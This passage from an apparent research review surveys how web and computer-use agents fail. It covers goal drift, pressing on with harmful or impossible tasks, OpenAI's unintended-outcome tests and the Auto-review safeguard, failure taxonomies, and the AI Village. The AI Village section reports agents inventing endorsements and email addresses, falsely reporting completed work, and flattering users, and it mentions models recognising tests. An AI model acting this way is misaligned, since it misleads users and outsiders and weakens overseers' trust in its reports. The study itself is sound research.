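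The experiment involved no web pages, and the models it tested are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a later study based on the same code, argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. Neither result gives a rate of drift for agents on websites, where the page often shows what the agent was doing, as when a half-filled booking form still displays the date.

### Pressing on when the agent should stop

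An agent can also make the opposite mistake and keep pursuing its stated goal when it should stop. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) call this blind goal-directedness. They tested nine models for it on 90 tasks in a simulated desktop with office programs, a browser and invented websites.

Thirty tasks become harmful only in context. In one, the user asks the agent to copy the text of a file into a comment on someone's post, and the file contains a death threat. Another thirty leave out something important. When asked to run "the script" that tidies a folder, agents often chose between two scripts by name and ran the one that deleted all the files. The last thirty are contradictory or impossible, such as finding a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago.

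A language model judged whether the agent showed the unwanted intention and whether the agent carried it out. On 48 runs that people also labelled, its judgments agreed with theirs 93.75% of the time. The table gives the results for seven of the nine models tested and the average for all nine. The last column shows the results when the agent was instructed to pause before every step and reflect on whether to proceed.

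| Model | Showed the intention | Carried it out | Showed the intention when asked to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 57.7% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 88.8% | 17.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 45.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 54.1% | 44.4% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview | 73.3% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 35.5% | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 38.9% | 21.1% |
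| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 41.3% | 61.4% |

The small Llama model did little damage only because it seldom finished what it started. Reflection helped Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 a lot, but it helped most of the other models less.

Some agents recognised that a request was flawed and tried to carry it out anyway. When a user asked to "protect" confidential files with a setting that would let anyone read and change them, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure, recommended a safer setting, and then typed the command for the insecure one. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition was unrealistic on a 54 GB disk, then tried to create it because the user had asked.

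The 80.8% average doesn't measure how often the fault occurs in ordinary work, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until the tasks reliably produced it. They also counted cases where the agent obeyed an explicit but unwise instruction, as with the file settings. Some users would want the agent to obey such an instruction, perhaps after one warning. The death threat case is more clearly a fault, because the user may not know what the file contains.

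Zhang, Sun and colleagues saw a similar contrast with their frozen steps. The models that hardly ever fell for a pop-up still responded unfaithfully to between 35% and 65% of tasks with an unreachable goal, for example by clicking a button that didn't exist.

### Whether curing one fault worsens the other

None of these experiments trained a model to resist distractions and then checked whether it had become worse at stopping when it should. There is some reason to expect this, because an agent that resists distraction gives little weight to anything on the page outside its task, which often includes the sign that it should stop. If developers reward a model only for finishing the stated task, it may learn to ignore the death threat as well as the pop-up.

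The conflict is avoidable, though, because an agent can use information on a page without following instructions there. Whoever wrote a pop-up with an instruction to click has no authority over the task, whereas a threat in a file is information about what the user is about to publish. A developer could train a model on both cases and reward it for ignoring the pop-up's instruction and acting on what it learns from the file.

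Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on whether models that ignore pop-ups are also less willing to stop. Some results suggest this trade-off. GPT-5.1 ignored pop-ups in the shop, and its predecessor GPT-5 continued in 85.5% of Shayegani and colleagues' tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked many pop-ups, and the two earlier Claude models were the most willing to stop. However, these results come from different model versions on different tests. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested the same models on both faults, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest error rate on both pop-ups and unreachable goals.

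The detailed rules in the shop led GPT-4o to click fewer pop-ups and buy fewer unwanted items. They also lowered GPT-5.1's purchase completion rate from 53% to 9% when an extra item appeared in the cart. Stopping may be the right response there, and in some runs the agent removed the item and finished the order. The banners are a better test of excessive caution, since the agent only has to ignore them. With the rules, GPT-5.1's completion rate fell by 2 percentage points for ordinary banners and 13 for personalised ones. The 13-point drop amounts to about six of the 45 tasks and could be chance.

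The detailed rules had another side effect on GPT-4o, which sometimes wrote that it was unable to proceed but didn't cite a rule or issue the stop command. The harness couldn't interpret these replies. A developer would find it hard to tell such a run from an ordinary breakdown.

### OpenAI's figures for unintended outcomes

The newest figures on computer-use agents that overstep come from OpenAI's own tests, released with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI ran several models on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour and measured how often they caused outcomes the user hadn't intended.

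| Model | Unintended outcomes | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Astra caused fewer unintended outcomes than Sol and didn't complete less work, since it also scored higher on OSWorld 2.0. But OpenAI changed many parts of the training between the two models, so we can't tell from the figures which change helped or whether any of them made another fault worse.

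The second column adds Auto-review, a safeguard that can block an action before the agent takes it. It removed about four-fifths of Sol's unintended outcomes, nearly as many as replacing Sol with Astra did. Users of older models may therefore benefit a lot from a check outside the model.

For the first column, OpenAI used a generic harness without Auto-review or its usual rules on asking for confirmation. It notes that users of its Codex product don't encounter this setup, and that the companies' own safeguards and computer tools still differ. The comparison with Claude is therefore less precise than the decimal places make it look. Also, if OpenAI picked tasks on which Sol had already misbehaved, almost any other model would look better by comparison.

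The tasks were chosen to provoke trouble, so 2.4% is not the chance that Astra will overstep on an ordinary task. The figure also doesn't cover every way of getting sidetracked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists unauthorised transactions, lost data, excessive access and circumvented controls as examples of the harm its browsing and workplace tests check for. An agent that Spent ten minutes looking at photographs of Yellowstone and then finished its task would probably pass.

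A few days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add a caution about its alignment tests in general: the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings, partly because a model may recognise that it is in a test.

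## What recorded runs show about where tasks go wrong

Planting a distraction tests whether an agent can handle one known hazard. Researchers learn what goes wrong without planted distractions by collecting failed runs, replaying them, and tracing each failure back to the mistake.

### Finding the step that doomed a run

The person replaying a run, called a coder, looks for the earliest step that made the task fail and assigns it a cause from a fixed list, called a coding scheme. It has to be the earliest step because one mistake often leads to others, as the wrongly saved customer did in *SaaS-Bench*.

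Dong and colleagues applied this method to the 150 failure verdicts in their audit. They excluded runs that a benchmark had wrongly scored as failures or that had too little evidence, which left 122 genuine failures. For each run, they coded the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful, so mistakes the agent later fixed didn't count.

Software can do part of the work of finding where a run went wrong. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare failed runs with successful ones and mark the first step where the agent's action contradicted the successful runs. If an agent got stuck in a loop, the program marked the step where the loop began. In one task, the agent had to find a place in Pennsylvania where the TV series *The Chair* was filmed. At step 3 it opened the page for a 2007 film of the same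 name, and every later step concerned the wrong title.

This shortcut is imperfect because most websites offer several routes to the same page, so leaving the known route isn't always a mistake. Even when it is, the agent may recover.

### Three lists of causes

Dong and colleagues sort failures into three tiers. Planning failures include breaking a requirement, repeating a plan that doesn't work, and relying on a feature that doesn't exist. Execution failures include clicking the wrong place, giving a tool invalid arguments, and losing information from an earlier step. Checking failures include stopping too early, skipping or botching a check, and repeating an action that changes nothing.

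The Universal Verifier, the judge that Rosset and colleagues built, also diagnoses failures. Its scheme has seven categories:

- selection, such as choosing the wrong product or date
- hallucination, meaning claims that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support
- execution and strategy
- critical points, where the agent stops too soon or goes too far
- ambiguity in the task
- side effects
- tool interaction, such as a call with wrong arguments

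Rosset and colleagues count 24 subcodes, but their printed list has 29 entries, seven of which are catch-all "other" entries. The verifier marks every failure in a run, so a single run can have several failures marked.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues sort failures into only four categories. A program uses fixed rules to check whether the agent ended with a wrong answer, repeated itself, or made no reasonable attempt, and it labels the remaining failures "others". Its labels matched people's on 37 of 40 test runs.

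The same run can get quite different labels under each scheme. Suppose the restaurant's database shows that the agent booked a table for two when the user wanted one for four. Dong and colleagues would probably code a missed check, because the agent never confirmed the party size. The Universal Verifier could mark two failures, the wrong number in the booking and the false final message. The four-category scheme would record only that the agent ended with a wrong answer.

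Dong and colleagues use "execution" to mean the mechanics of carrying out a step, while Rosset and colleagues also include arithmetic slips, skipped subtasks and stopping early. Execution is the smallest of the three tiers in the audit but the largest category in the Universal Verifier's counts on Online-Mind2Web because of this difference in definition, so the two results don't conflict.

### Poor checking and planning outnumber misplaced clicks

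The audit's 122 genuine failures break down as follows:

| Cause | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Checking** | **48** | **39.3%** |
| Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 | 29.5% |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
| Missed or botched a check | 4 | 3.3% |
| **Planning** | **43** | **35.2%** |
| Repeated a plan that didn't work | 20 | 16.4% |
| Broke a requirement | 18 | 14.8% |
| Relied on a feature that doesn't exist | 5 | 4.1% |
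| **Execution** | **17** | **13.9%** |
| Clicked the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Gave a tool invalid arguments | 6 | 4.9% |
| Lost earlier information | 2 | 1.6% |
| **Outside the three tiers** | **6** | **4.9%** |
| **Ambiguous** | **8** | **6.6%** |

Errors in checking and planning together account for 91 failures, compared with nine for misplaced clicks. In one run on WorkArena, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

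The count of nine failures attributed to clicking may be too low. A single missed click rarely ruins a run, because the agent can easily correct it. If the agent repeats the missed click twenty times, though, a coder may reasonably record the problem as a failure to notice the miss. Some of the 36 runs with useless repetition could have begun with a missed click. The audit is better at showing where an agent could still have saved the run than at showing what first went wrong, so better clicking might prevent more than nine of these failures.

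The order of the top two causes is also uncertain. Repetition counts as a planning failure if the agent has no other strategy, and as a checking failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that an action had no effect. A coder has to infer which applies from the agent's notes. Moving three runs from checking to planning would put planning first. The two language models that coded every run reached a kappa of only 0.41 on causes, compared with 0.71 on whether the failure was genuine. The gap between these causes and execution is much more certain, because execution would account for only 25 runs even if all eight ambiguous runs were execution failures.

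Coders also depend on what the harness saved. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, one model changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and the other 13. In the restaurant run, no screenshot shows the party size after the agent tried to change it, so even a coder who knew the booking was wrong couldn't tell whether the click had missed the "4" or the menu had closed as the page loaded.

People who judge agent runs sometimes fill gaps in the screenshots from general knowledge. One of Rosset and colleagues' annotators gave an agent credit for listing the services at several UPS locations because the services sounded normal for UPS, although none of them appeared in the screenshots.

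### Five ways to misread a page

An agent can look at a page before acting and still misunderstand it. The three schemes have no separate counts for the following mistakes, so their totals can't show how common each one is.

An agent may read a page before it has finished loading. For example, it might take a screenshot of a restaurant's booking form before the free tables appear, see an empty list, and tell the user that Friday is full. Waiting a second and checking again would avoid the mistake, but it can be hard to tell that waiting is necessary because a list that is still loading can look just like an empty one.

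An agent may also miss information behind another tab or below the visible part of the page, like the better subscription offer on the copied Austrian news site. In an example from Rosset and colleagues, an agent had to find the highest-ranked team in the Western Conference of the National Hockey League. The conference has two divisions, the Central and the Pacific, but the agent checked only the Central, so it could have given the correct answer only by luck.

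Agents can go wrong by assuming that a filter or option is in force. One user wanted a weekly house cleaner. The agent selected "weekly" on one platform but recommended a cleaner from another source without confirming that this cleaner offered weekly visits. One annotator also missed this until they read the verifier's reasons. Jang and colleagues instruct the judge for Odysseys to count a filter only if its effect is visible in the results.

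A page can also change after the agent has looked at it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that elements can move, appear, or stay clickable while the value beside them changes. If a banner loads above a booking form and pushes the times down, a click meant for 7 pm may land on 6:30. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents on different machines, reports a small test in which option A was selected when the agent looked at the page, and another program then switched it to B. In both runs, the agent went ahead intending A, and the page applied B. A safeguard that compared versions of the page couldn't detect the switch when no new snapshot had been taken after it.

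An agent may mistake some other change on the page for a confirmation. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Gaur and Lane, 2026) gives an invented example of an agent shopping for wireless headphones under $200. A cookie banner covers the "Add to Cart" button. The agent clicks "Accept" on the banner and takes the resulting page as a sign that the headphones are in the cart. When it finds the cart empty, it starts a new search and heads for the checkout with a $350 wired pair. The paper has no experiments, but the mistake is plausible because the page visibly changes just when the agent expects it to. A check that looks only for a change on the page would miss the mistake.

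### How often agents get stuck

Gaur and Lane also cite a finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck midway in nearly 50% of its runs on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. The figure comes from a March 2026 paper by Wang, Gooding and colleagues. Its introduction describes the figure as a share of all runs, but its failure analysis reports that stuck runs made up roughly 42% to 49% of the *failures* of Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of a smaller model, Gemma.

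The two figures for Gemini can't both be right. It solved 23.0% of the tasks and failed 77%, so 49% of its failures would be about 38% of all runs. The lower figure is probably correct because it matches the detailed breakdown, but it may still miss some loops. The rules check for a wrong final answer before they check for repetition, so a run that looped and then ended with a wrong answer counts only as a wrong answer.

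The share was similar in the audit by Dong and colleagues, where runs that repeated a bad plan and runs that repeated a useless action together made up 56 of 122 failures, or 46%. The two studies used different agents and only some of the same websites, so their agreement is some evidence that repetition was a common failure among agents of that period.

Many harnesses give the model the whole accessibility tree at every step, often 20,000 to 80,000 tokens, even if nothing has changed. Gaur and Lane argue that the old page text makes it harder for the model to recognise that it has already visited a page.

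*WebFovea* (2026) describes a harness that checks whether each action an agent takes on a live website changes the page. Before and after every action, it records the page's address, title, text length, scroll position and a few other features. If they all match, it tells the model that nothing changed and names the element under the click. Accurate feedback alone didn't change the model's behaviour, so the harness also enforces limits that the model can't override.

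Such feedback can also be wrong. An early version of the harness checked only the main page for changes. When the agent clicked successfully inside a frame (a separate page embedded in the main one), the harness reported no detectable change, and the model abandoned an action that had worked.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues had more success with a list of subgoals. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed its earlier screenshots and actions, decided which subgoals it had achieved, and planned the next step. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, which means it completed about 15 more tasks. The improvement supports the view that many of these failures come from poor planning or checking, but it can't show which matters more, because the method helps with both.

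Dong and colleagues suggest finding loops in recorded runs by searching for repeated actions with no change between screenshots. This needs no language model, but it would also flag an agent that was sensibly waiting for a slow page. They haven't tested its accuracy.

### Long errands that never reach the result

On Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement in 97.8% of the easy tasks and 11.0% of the hard ones. To find out why, Jang and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, flag and describe interesting cases in the recorded runs, then reviewed its descriptions themselves. This procedure is looser than the audit's.

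Opus 4.6 met no requirements in 12 runs. In six of them, it kept researching and never produced the document the user wanted. GPT-5.4 met no requirements in seven runs. In four of them, it wrote a long, correct plan but stopped after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser.

Both models got stuck on tasks with many parallel parts. On tasks like planning the trip to all 30 baseball stadiums, they often spent the whole run on the first stage, such as collecting game schedules, and never got to the flights, hotels or final document.

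These runs had a limit of 100 steps, which Opus 4.6 reached on 39% of the tasks. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200, its completion rate rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. More than half of its failures at 100 steps were therefore runs that the limit cut short. Someone who read only the shorter recordings might have blamed all the failures on poor planning. The slowness is still a fault for users, since 100 steps take Opus 4.6 about half an hour.

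Some tasks still failed when the agent had extra steps. In a task about a birthday weekend in New York, Opus 4.6 used 140 of its 200 steps comparing one hotel chain's rates for every weekend in May. It filtered a list of baseball games but never opened the pages with the prices, and it ran out of steps without writing the summary. In another task, it opened seven or eight pages about clinical trials, then switched to writing a script to fetch the data. The document stayed empty, and the run met none of the task's seven requirements.

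Raising the step limit from 100 to 200 did not help the small model Qwen 3.5-9B. It completed one of 76 hard tasks in the first 100 steps and no more in the next 100, while Opus 4.6's completion rate on the same tasks rose from about 10% to 65%. Qwen reached the limit in only 10.5% of its runs, and it often switched back and forth between tabs without finishing any part of the task, so it evidently lacked the ability to do the tasks and not just enough steps.

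### Agents that finish with a wrong or incomplete answer

An agent can also finish a run with a neatly presented but wrong answer. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (June 2026) tested this with questions whose answers are spread across several pages, such as the submission deadlines for every part of a conference. Its agents used a search tool and read pages as text, without clicking through a graphical interface. Most of the results come from small models that the researchers trained for the study.

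Training increased the number of questions the agents answered much more than the number they got fully correct. Before training, the base model gave a final answer to 50.7% of the 150 test questions and got 22.0% fully correct. The best of the trained versions answered 96.0% and got 33.3% fully correct. The share of given answers that were fully correct therefore fell from 43% to 35%.

The training reward helps explain this. It gave credit for a well-formed answer and for using the tools, as well as for correct facts. One answer with no correct facts earned 0.8, more than the agent would have earned by not answering.

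The study defines three kinds of failure precisely enough for a program to look for them:

- In a **search loop**, the agent makes at least five similar searches in a row and finds nothing new. One agent kept searching for a database journal's editorial board and reported "not found" for all six years, although it had already retrieved relevant roles under other titles.
- In an **early stop**, the agent answers before using half of its allowed rounds and has found less than 60% of the required items. Asked for a list of *Angry Birds* series, agents stopped after finding two of seven.
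- In a **synthesis collapse**, the agent finds at least 80% of the relevant facts but loses them when it writes the answer. One agent found different deadlines for different parts of a 2002 software conference, then gave all eight parts the same date.

Of the 100 imperfect runs by the best trained model, 25 had a search loop, 39 stopped early and 18 lost facts the model had found. Some runs had more than one of these faults, and 29 had none. Only 16 of the base model's 117 imperfect runs stopped early, which fits the explanation that the reward encouraged quick answers.

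A larger budget helped the trained agents much less than it had helped Opus 4.6. With four times the text budget, the best trained model answered 99.3% of the questions but got only 32.0% fully correct. The trained agents typically stopped after seven or eight of their 16 rounds, so few of them ran out of rounds. An agent that stops early needs something that prompts it to keep searching, such as a list of the items still missing.

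### Whether stronger models fail in the same way

The mix of failures differs between models. Rosset and colleagues ran their diagnosis on Fara-7B and on GPT-5, which completed far more tasks. The table shows the average number of failures per run in the three largest categories on two sets of web tasks, Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench.

| Test and model | Selection | Hallucination | Execution and strategy |
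|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 0.724 | 0.905 | 1.456 |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 0.331 | 0.404 | 0.879 |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 0.785 | 1.078 | 0.988 |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 0.485 | 0.495 | 1.054 |

On WebTailBench, GPT-5 had less than half as many hallucinations as Fara-7B but slightly more failures of execution and strategy, which made up about a third of Fara-7B's failures and half of GPT-5's. A language model categorized the failures. The human labels that Rosset and colleagues collected cover only how well each run went, so they can't confirm the causes.

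The audit's figures are more likely to be out of date because most of its runs came from the 2025 collection by Lù and colleagues, whose agents used models such as GPT-4o. Failures such as clicking the same button 27 times may be much rarer now. Opus 4.6's failures on Odysseys already look different, since it was often still doing useful work when it ran out of steps. A developer who uses GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would learn more from categorizing a few dozen of that agent's failed runs than from the audit's percentages.

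## Agents in everyday use

Benchmark testers choose the tasks and usually the websites. Other evidence comes from people who watched agents at work, complained about them online or tried them on their own tasks. It shows how failures look to the people they affect, and it includes failures that testers didn't think to test for. Most of it can't show how often failures happen, because nobody counted the successful runs.

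### The AI Village

The AI Digest, a research initiative, runs the AI Village, in which agents pursue open-ended goals on the real web. Each agent has its own Linux computer, a Google workspace and a group chat with the others. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* covers 19 models and 16 goals between April and December of that year. The goals included raising money for charity and selling merchandise, and each ran for 20 to 80 hours. Anyone can replay the sessions and read the agents' chat and memory files.

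Tekofsky calls the events "existence proofs" that a behaviour can happen. The Village runs one copy of each model with one accumulated memory, so a habit may be particular to that copy rather than typical of the model. The agents also influence each other.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, November 2025) describes two weeks in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An email program will usually accept a message to an address that doesn't exist, and the message bounces later. A log of the agents' clicks would therefore show about ten times as many emails as were delivered.

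The recordings show how one of the false claims grew. The agents had built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Only Heifer International answered, and it turned them down in two separate replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had understood the rejection it received, and its memory file held both that rejection and Sonnet's claim. Over dozens of emails, it came to describe the tool as validated by Heifer and in use around the world. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account from 2026, adds that agents eventually credited Heifer with using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

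Besides misleading outsiders with these emails, agents gave false reports about their own work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails for its online store and had set up Instagram and Google pages. A fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at Mahjong when it had not matched any pieces.

The models can't be ranked by honesty from these emails because the agents sent such different numbers of them. In the campaign for a word game, most of the Claude agents were accurate at first but began inventing things after five to ten emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, but might have invented things if it had sent more. GPT-5 also sent seven, and some of them contained made-up endorsements.

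It is hard to say whether any of this was deliberate. The Village team later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did so, such as reporting a fake web address or an action it never took. That is about 0.06% of the summaries, not the share of reports that were false. The reasoning behind the false emails mostly contained no such intention, so a search for stated intentions would miss most of them. Before Sonnet 3.7 invented figures for the game's audience, for example, its reasoning mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance".

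### How a guess becomes a settled fact

The models don't learn while they work in the Village, so an agent's only information about its past is what the harness passes back to it. According to Kozobarich, each session begins with a prompt that includes the goal, recent chat and the agent's memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it and works from the shorter version.

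A summary can leave out the uncertainty attached to a conclusion. Suppose the agent in the restaurant example notes "clicked 4 for party size, page still loading, may not have registered". The next summary might read "party size set to 4", and the one after that "table booked for four". Agents often notice such a mismatch within a session and check their action logs, but after a few summaries they have no reason to check.

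OpenAI's o3 was especially prone to this. When it couldn't find real data, it made up plausible placeholders and later treated them as real. While the agents were planning an event, it came to believe in a nonexistent 93-person contact list. The other agents believed it too and lost more than eight hours as a result. Kozobarich describes what may be the same episode, in which agents spent a day searching for an imaginary document. Their logs proved only that they had searched. When people told them that the document didn't exist, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting.

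Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory file filled with reports of broken web pages. Most of these faults were its own misclicks, but the notes led it to expect broken pages, so it blamed the next misclick on the website too. It spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy of the model would have developed the same belief, which nobody can tell from a single copy.

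Newer models have had similar trouble. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 came to hold an odd belief. The agent had noticed that the Village's agents were mostly talking to themselves on social networks for AI agents, so it saved a list of threads to avoid. After its memory was compressed, the list's purpose had changed to preventing "context collapse within the simulation".

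In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 concluded that someone had impersonated it. A pseudonymous viewer, floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, reconstructed the events from the Village's time-stamped recordings:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 owed play money to a user called Bayesian on Manifold Markets, a prediction site.
2. On August 6, someone asked Opus 4.5 to tell Opus 4.6 to send Bayesian everything it had. Opus 4.5 passed this on to the other agents and to a user called aydi.
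3. Opus 4.6 refused. Opus 4.5 told two other users, but not aydi, so its conversation with aydi still ended with the request to pay.
4. That afternoon, another agent, GLM-5.2, described the messages about the loan as a coordinated pressure campaign, and this became the agents' shared account.
5. The next morning, Opus 4.5 read its own messages to aydi. It had no memory of sending them and they contradicted the shared account, so it suspected a hack.

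GLM-5.2 accepted the story, and three of the agents presented it as fact in a draft blog post. The site's message record was correct, but the agent relied on its memory instead. The viewer also thinks the talk of a pressure campaign led Opus 4.6 to refuse to repay the loan at all, though that is harder to establish from the recordings than who sent which message.

An agent can also wrongly retract a true report. Davis (2025), in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, describes leaving a comment on Opus 4.5's blog and getting a reply from the agent. Sonnet 4.5 then mistakenly looked for the comment on its own blog, didn't find it, and announced a "false completion". When Opus 4.5 went to check, it clicked a comment icon that opened an empty reply form, and took this as proof that it had never replied. It posted a second reply, and only then found both replies on the page. It still published an article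 repeating the claim that it had imagined the first reply.

Checking the page is usually good advice, but here the agent misread the page when it checked, so it posted a duplicate blog comment. That does little harm, but the same mistake could cause real problems with a restaurant booking.

Tekofsky's review of 2025 found that agents from late in the year tended to be more truthful and to stay on task longer than those from the spring. The August 2026 case shows that the memory problem persisted despite those gains. That case predates the release of GPT-6 Astra, and stronger models may write more careful summaries.

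### Neglected goals and unwanted emails

Village agents have also spent long stretches on work that did little to advance their assigned goal. In a five-day contest to play as many games as possible, GPT-5 spent a day and a half writing a spreadsheet and trying to share it, according to AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*. Davis describes another case in which the goal was to start a blog, but most of the agents were trying to repair software left over from a project the month before, apparently following o3's lead.

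The problem took new forms in the 2026 fundraiser. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history to monitor what was going on. Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for AI agents and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. The agents directed most of their promotion at other AIs, which rarely have money to donate.

The agents raised $510 in 2026, compared with about $2,000 in 2025. These totals are not a fair comparison of the models, because in 2025 people could help the agents through the chat, and many of those who followed along also donated. By 2026, the chat was closed to people and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. Tekofsky considers the newer agents more capable because they produced several websites and a promotional video.

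When goals are this open, whether an agent got sidetracked is partly a matter of opinion. A spreadsheet, for example, might help with a contest up to a point. Kozobarich argues that agents lack a stable sign that they have finished, so they either keep producing material or stop too early.

An agent can also do what it was asked and still cause offence. In December 2025, the Village's goal was to perform acts of kindness, and its agents decided to send thank-you emails. Rob Pike, a well-known programmer, received one and was furious. Willison, a software developer, tried to trace the email's origin on his blog. The agent's log of the email could be entirely accurate, since the problem was that Pike didn't want it.

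### What users complain about

In October 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an agent mode. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* predicted that the agent mode would need at least a few more model upgrades to work as advertised. This was one writer's impression from the first days, and it doesn't identify a particular fault. Users who have worked with agents for months give more detail.

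For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, such as going beyond the request or falsely claiming to have done something. They excluded general complaints, service outages and cases where the model wasn't good enough for the task.

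The researchers built a first list of categories from 120 posts. They then had GPT-5.1 search larger and larger samples for cases that didn't fit, and reviewed its suggestions by hand until no new categories appeared. The final list has 23. GPT-5.1 sorted the full collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing the model's answers. On average, 95% of the model's detections matched the labels they agreed on, but the model missed about a third of the failures. The true miss rate could be higher, because the model had already flagged most of the 95 posts.

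In 679 cases, or 10.3% of the failures, the agent reported actions that it hadn't performed as stated. In one, an agent said that it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one hadn't changed. Only three categories of failure were larger: running on without progress (15.4%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) and departing from the agreed plan (11.5%).

The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many runs end in a false report. Experiments can measure that by comparing an agent's report with the page. The complaints are also mainly about programming, since about 74% of the posts that described a failure came from the Claude, Cursor and GitHub Copilot communities, which Mittal and colleagues class as coding-focused. They break the failures down by community and month but not by type of task, so their counts don't show what share involved browser work.

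To learn how common the failures are, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who use agents often, most of them software engineers or researchers. Each person read short scenarios for five of the categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. The answers had almost no relation to the Reddit counts (a rank correlation of 0.03). Five of the 23 categories show how far apart the two can be:

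| What the agent did | Share of failures on Reddit | People surveyed who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Ran on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounded more certain than it should have | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposed private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Gave in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Responded to criticism with flattery or apologies | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |

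People probably post less about flattery than about privacy leaks, which make better stories. Memory is unreliable too. Only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind before they saw any scenarios.

The people surveyed also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. They rated false reports of completed actions, among other failures, as both severe and hard to spot. If they are right, complaints will undercount false reports in particular, because users who believe a report won't complain about it. These ratings are opinions, but laboratory studies can test whether people miss such errors.

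### Tasks that users set themselves

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had users compare agents. A user picks a Windows or Linux computer in the cloud, opens websites or uploads files, and writes a task. Two agents, whose names are hidden until the user votes, then attempt it on identical machines. The user watches recordings of both, judges whether each one succeeded, and says which was better.

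The researchers collected 3,418 votes, about half from the public and half from paid participants. They dropped duplicates, off-topic requests and the weakest models, which left 2,201 votes on 12 agents. Three other people labelled a sample of 100 runs and agreed fairly well on both success and preference.

The votes produce a rating for each agent, as in chess. If agents A and B have ratings *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, the chance that a user prefers A is:

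1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R<sub>B</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*)/400</sup>)

| Agent | Rating | Runs that users judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

By this formula, users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to Operator about 64% of the time. These models are now old, but the comparison with fixed benchmarks is still useful. Operator and UI-TARS-1.5 rank below Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this ranking, although both rank above it on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, had a reported score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified.

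The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. Users' instructions averaged about 17 words and often left out details, and many had no single right answer. When Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of the tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, the agents ranked differently in the two halves. UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the half that resembled the benchmark.

CoAct-1 often wrote code for tasks better done with a few clicks. Errors in its code didn't show up in the recording, so users saw it fail for no visible reason. Its low rating is based on only 110 votes and may partly reflect work that users couldn't see.

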